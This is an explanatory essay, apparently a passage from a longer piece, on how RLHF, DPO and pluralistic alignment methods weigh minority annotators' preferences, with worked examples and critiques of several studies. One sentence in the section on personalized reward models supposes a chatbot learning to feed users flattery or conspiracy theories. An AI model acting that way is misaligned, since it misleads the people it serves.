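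*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a chatbot trained without a penalty follows the majority and completely disregards the minority. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates this result under the name "preference collapse". It also shows that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has an implied reward equal to the penalty strength times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its starting probability. If DPO learns to predict an 80 to 20 vote, the gap between the two responses' implied rewards must again be ln 4, so a penalty strength of 0.1 again leads to odds of about a million to one.

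These odds are the training target, and real training may stop well short of them. The effect of a penalty strength of 0.1 also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten. The odds depend on the starting model too. If it gives B 999 times for every A, the odds at a strength of 1 are 3,996 to 1, far from the human split.

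*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different form of regularization, which makes the chatbot's probabilities match those implied by the reward model. In the simplest case, developers would replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, which rewards varied answers. Each answer's probability would then be proportional to e^score, regardless of the starting model. The paper recommends this only for questions that depend on opinion or preference, because a chatbot should not give a wrong drug dosage 20% of the time just because 20% of annotators preferred it.

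Even on questions of taste, matching the votes helps the minority only to a limited extent. The chatbot gives A in one conversation out of five, both to the 20% who prefer A and to the 80% who prefer B. The share of people who get their preferred answer on a given occasion is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, compared with 80% if the chatbot always gives B. And if a developer sets the chatbot to always give its most probable answer, everyone gets B again.

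### Did keeping every rating help?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters change a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered 1,761 answers, or about three per answer.

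The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the models' scores before this training.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each item, rounded | −0.229 |
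| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only items on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that majority voting weakens alignment by suppressing minority perspectives.

The other rows make it doubtful that majority voting did poorly because it suppresses minority views. Averaging leaves one label per item and no record of disagreement, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. Random selection doesn't favor the majority. If one person in three dissents, that person's rating has a one in three chance of being selected, so over many items dissenting views appear about as often as in the full data. If the explanation were right, random selection should have done better than majority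 voting, but it did slightly worse.

Majority voting and random selection may also have been more alike than they sound, because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings. If they choose 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, and breaking the tie at random means picking one person's rating. Averaging uses all three ratings and gives 3.

The results fit a simpler explanation, that training works better when it uses more of the ratings. The full dataset had 5,475 ratings, while majority voting, averaging and random selection each left at most 1,761 labels. The supplement describes the set of unanimous items only as smaller, but it probably had around 260, since people disagreed in about 85% of cases across the five qualities. A fairer test would give every method the same number of training examples. The number of labels can't explain everything, though, because averaging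 did much better than majority voting with the same number of items. A rounded average of three ratings is probably just a less noisy label than a single rating.

Averaging gives a dissenter some influence. Ratings of 2, 2 and 5 average to 3, while the majority label is 2. So the experiment supports using every rating, but it doesn't support the claim that a model has to learn who disagreed.

Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents minorities. In another experiment in the study, models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those from models trained on men's ratings. The men had been more lenient, with 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating. A model that reflected the men's judgments more faithfully would therefore look worse on this measure. Ali and colleagues write that inclusive approaches enhance safety, but they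 measured only safety, using toxicity scores from one AI judge, and did not measure inclusiveness.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, suggest a more direct measure called minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority group is than it would be with a model trained for that group. To measure it, researchers would have to ask members of the group to judge the finished models' answers.

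### Four ways to give the 20% more influence

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled votes. These alternatives differ in what they would give someone who prefers A and in how much developers must know about their annotators.

| Approach | What someone in the 20% gets | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Several reward models that match the vote | A in one conversation out of five, or A on request | the share of votes for each answer |
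| Training for the worst-off group | A about half the time, or a compromise | each annotator's group |
| A reward model for each user or cluster | A nearly always, once the system knows the person | many comparisons from each person |
| A jury of reward models | A nearly always or nearly never, depending on the seats | individual votes, plus any traits that define the seats |

These are the results if each approach works as intended, which is a generous assumption for all of them.

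### Several reward models that match the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training a small set of reward models and a separate chatbot for each. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for any two answers, the share of reward models that score B higher equals the share of people who prefer B. Five equally weighted reward models could match the 80 to 20 vote if four scored B higher and one scored A higher. Developers can then optimize each chatbot as strongly as they like. Four will nearly always give B, and the fifth will nearly always give A.

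A company could pick one of these chatbots at random for each request, in proportion to the weights, so that everyone gets A 20% of the time. It could also show several answers together or merge them into one. Or it could choose the chatbot that best fits a preference the user has stated. This last option would help the 20% the most.

The method needs several votes on each comparison but not the annotators' names or groups. This is good for privacy, but it means the reward models don't necessarily correspond to real people. As with soft labels, the vote shares don't show whether the same people dissented on two questions. In a set of five reward models, one model could reward both minority answers, or two models could reward one each. In the second case, no chatbot will suit someone who dissents on both questions.

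The researchers build the set by training one reward model on the vote shares, then training each new one on the remaining errors and recalculating the weights. They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with up to eight reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter language model. They compared the sets with an ideal single ranking that always puts the majority's answer first. On an 80 to 20 vote, this ranking has a squared error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Two to four reward models were enough to beat it on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six.

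The comparison slightly favors the method, because an ordinary reward model with a gap of ln 4 also predicts the 80% exactly and would have zero error on that vote. The main advantage of several reward models is that the minority's answer can survive strong optimization, but the experiment tested this only indirectly. The researchers had each reward model rank 100 generated answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train chatbots. In one of the four datasets, scores from AI models took the place of human annotators. The researchers also didn't ask people with minority views whether they liked the resulting answers better.

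Halpern and colleagues also show that developers can remove "outlier" reward models while keeping the loss of calibration within a known limit. The goal is to exclude extreme viewpoints that most annotators would strongly reject, but the test for an outlier is how often a reward model disagrees with annotators in general. If the same 80% of annotators disagree with the other 20% on every comparison, the minority's reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time, and the majority's does so 20% of the time. A rule that removes any model with more than three times the lowest disagreement rate would remove the minority's model, much as the 85% cutoff removed the strict annotators.

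### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of people but only one chatbot. It trains the chatbot to maximize the average score of the group whose average is lowest, minus the usual KL penalty. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which measures a society's welfare by that of its least satisfied members.

Suppose each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other answer at 0. If the chatbot gives B with probability q, the larger group gets q on average and the smaller group gets 1 − q. Ignoring the KL penalty, the lower of these two values is highest when q = 0.5, so the 20% get A half the time. A group of 2% would too, because group size doesn't affect the result. If both groups value a third answer at 0.7, the chatbot should always give that one, although it is neither group's favorite.

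Much depends on whether one group's scores can be compared with another's. In the earlier example of unequal benefits, the 80% gained 0.1 from their preferred answer and the 20% gained 1.0 from theirs, A. If the chatbot gives the majority's answer with probability q, the two groups' average gains are equal when 0.1q = 1 − q, so q is about 0.91. The people who care most would get A only about 9% of the time, because that is enough to make them as well off as everyone else.

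Comparisons reveal only the gaps within each group's scores, so they don't establish which group is worst off. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted votes unchanged, but the group may no longer count as the worst off. So developers have to choose a common scale, and that choice can decide which group they help.

The average also covers all prompts. A religious minority might dislike every answer about its religion but still not count as the worst off, because it likes the answers about cooking and homework. Individual dissenters may get no help if they are scattered across the chosen groups.

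Training is also harder. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing goals makes training unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of compute. It presents an alternative that needs less compute.

### Rewards for particular users or clusters

A personalized reward model tries to predict what each user prefers. If its predictions were all correct, the 20% who prefer A would get A every time, and everyone else would still get B.

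It is difficult to learn who belongs to the 20%. Suppose its members choose answers like A in 70% of relevant comparisons, and everyone else does so in 30%. If a new user chooses an answer like A in two of three comparisons, the chance that this user belongs to the minority rises only from 20% to 37%, so the best guess is still B, the majority's answer. After seven such choices out of ten, the chance is 88%, and the best guess is A.

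Clustering reduces the data needed from each person, since a newcomer can share a reward model with others who make similar choices. But the majority within a cluster can still outvote dissenters, as happened in the annotation studies. Halpern and colleagues add that methods with a separate reward model for each cluster depend on fixed groups and work poorly when data are scarce, while full personalization can create echo chambers. A chatbot that learns that a user likes flattery or conspiracy theories may become very good at supplying them, which is a good reason to combine personalization with a minimum standard like Kazeev and Phan's.

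Steering a chatbot toward a country's values doesn't require a user's personal history. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a training dataset from an international survey of values. Training on it brought models closer to the value profiles of the countries they were meant to reflect, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. But these results concern what is typical of a country, and an Indian user who disagrees with most other Indians could find a chatbot with an "Indian" profile less suitable than the original.

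### Seats on a jury of reward models

Jury learning, in which developers openly choose whose predicted judgments count, could also supply the reward for training a chatbot. Each juror would be a model of one annotator's preferences, and the reward would be the average of the jurors' scores.

Suppose a jury has ten seats. Each majority juror scores B higher than A by 0.5, and each minority juror, who cares more, scores A higher than B by 2. With two minority seats, matching the minority's 20% share, the average gap is (8 × 0.5 − 2 × 2) / 10 = 0, so a chatbot that started out giving both answers equally often still does. With one minority seat, the gap is 0.25 in favor of B, and with three, it is 0.25 in favor of A. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a gap of 0.25 gives the favored answer odds of about 12 to 1, so going from one minority seat to three raises the chance that the chatbot gives A from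 8% to 92%.

No matter how open the choice of jurors is, the jury produces one score per answer, and strong optimization for that score produces nearly the same answer for everyone. A jury can change which side loses, but it can't by itself give different answers to people who want different things. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it also has trouble comparing scores, since a juror whose model produces larger numbers has more influence.

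### When people would accept more than one answer

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a method can take account of diverse groups and still fail to be plural, because it selects one answer where several were acceptable. Their opening example is when Malaysia became independent. "1957" refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A developer who wants a single best answer has to drop one of them. MaxMin-RLHF and juries both raise this problem, since the first selects one compromise and the second selects one winner.

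The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on topics likely to divide people by culture, religion, language or region. Three people judged three answers to each prompt and could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three people accepted each one. Choosing one winner per prompt made the first answer look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the other two. But the three answers had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73).

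The 79% is mainly evidence that participants were willing to accept most answers, not that the answers reflected different cultural views. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each person had an independent 65% chance of accepting each answer, about 80% of prompts would have at least two answers with majority support. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence of different cultural views, and Chua and colleagues give examples in which a discarded answer made sense from a local or practical point of view. The wins may also partly reflect tie-breaking, because ties are common with only three votes per answer, and a rule that gave them to the first answer would make that answer look dominant.

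The study didn't train a reward model, and a reward model doesn't have to pick a single winner. Two answers with equal scores keep their starting odds relative to each other, however strong the optimization is. But scores are rarely exactly equal. At a penalty strength of 0.01, a score gap of 0.1 turns even odds into about 22,000 to 1, so an answer that nearly everyone accepts can disappear because another is slightly more popular.

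Asking people which answers they would accept also helps show how much the 20% lose. Some of them may prefer A but be content with B, while others may find B offensive, and a forced choice records the same vote for both. A chatbot that always gives B does little harm if nearly all of the 20% accept it. If most of them reject it, there is much more reason to look for another answer or let users choose, even though the vote is still 80 to 20.

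Sometimes nobody can vote for the answer they want because the chatbot didn't offer it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 language models and found that the people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. The candidate answers in ordinary preference data were too similar for training to learn even some of the main ways values differ around the world. Prompting a model to deliberately vary its candidates greatly improved what the training methods could learn. Without that variety, a developer who keeps every vote and uses a separate reward model for each person may still have only nearly identical answers to choose from.

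### Training on the spread of opinion directly

Developers can also train a model on how opinion is divided instead of on preferences between answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a small model of 1 billion parameters, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The training target was the share of people who chose each option, as with the soft labels for classifiers.

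On questions held out of training, the trained model's average Wasserstein distance from the survey results was 0.13, while the original model's average across the dataset was 0.22. Temperature scaling alone reduced the distance to 0.17. So roughly half of the gain could come from making an overconfident model less certain, without teaching it which opinions people hold.

Open-ended questions were harder. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said when asked to name, for example, something people read besides books. On new questions, the distance between the model's answers and the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The trained model also lost some of its creative ability on other tasks. These side effects might be smaller in a larger model, but developers would have to test for them.

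The method requires only the vote shares, and someone in the 20% minority would see their opinion in about one answer out of five. This suits a model that simulates survey respondents but is rather odd for an assistant that gives advice. An assistant that had learned the shares could instead tell every user that about 80% of people hold one view and 20% the other, and explain both. This would need no information about the user, but it wouldn't help with requests such as writing a joke, which the chatbot has to either fulfill or refuse.

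### What developers disclose

People outside the companies can rarely tell how much influence a minority of annotators had. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The fullest information came from the early projects. A few described groups of about 30 to 40 annotators, most under 35 and highly educated. OpenAI published its full guidelines for InstructGPT. Anthropic published excerpts from its guidelines and was the only developer in the survey to release its comparison data.

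The early documents also show some choices that affect dissent. For one project, Anthropic excluded ties and the weakest preferences, which removed the comparisons where annotators were closest to indifferent. According to the social-choice survey by Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take a majority vote before training and disregard the vote shares as noise.

Later documents reveal much less. Chalkidis found no information about how developers of recent models select or train their annotators, and the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain whether or how the companies use human comparisons. Commercial secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis also suggests that companies now focus on reasoning and agents, that they may have little new to report, and that AI-generated feedback has replaced much of the human feedback. With AI feedback, the influence of minority views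 may depend less on how developers count votes than on who writes the principles that the AI judge applies.

Chalkidis found no sign that any of these companies had adopted the pluralistic methods that researchers propose, but the newest documents in the survey date from August 2025, and a company could be using such a method without describing it. To let outsiders check whether a 20% minority had any effect, a company would have to publish at least the vote shares, the rule for combining them, and how often the finished chatbot gives the minority's preferred answer.
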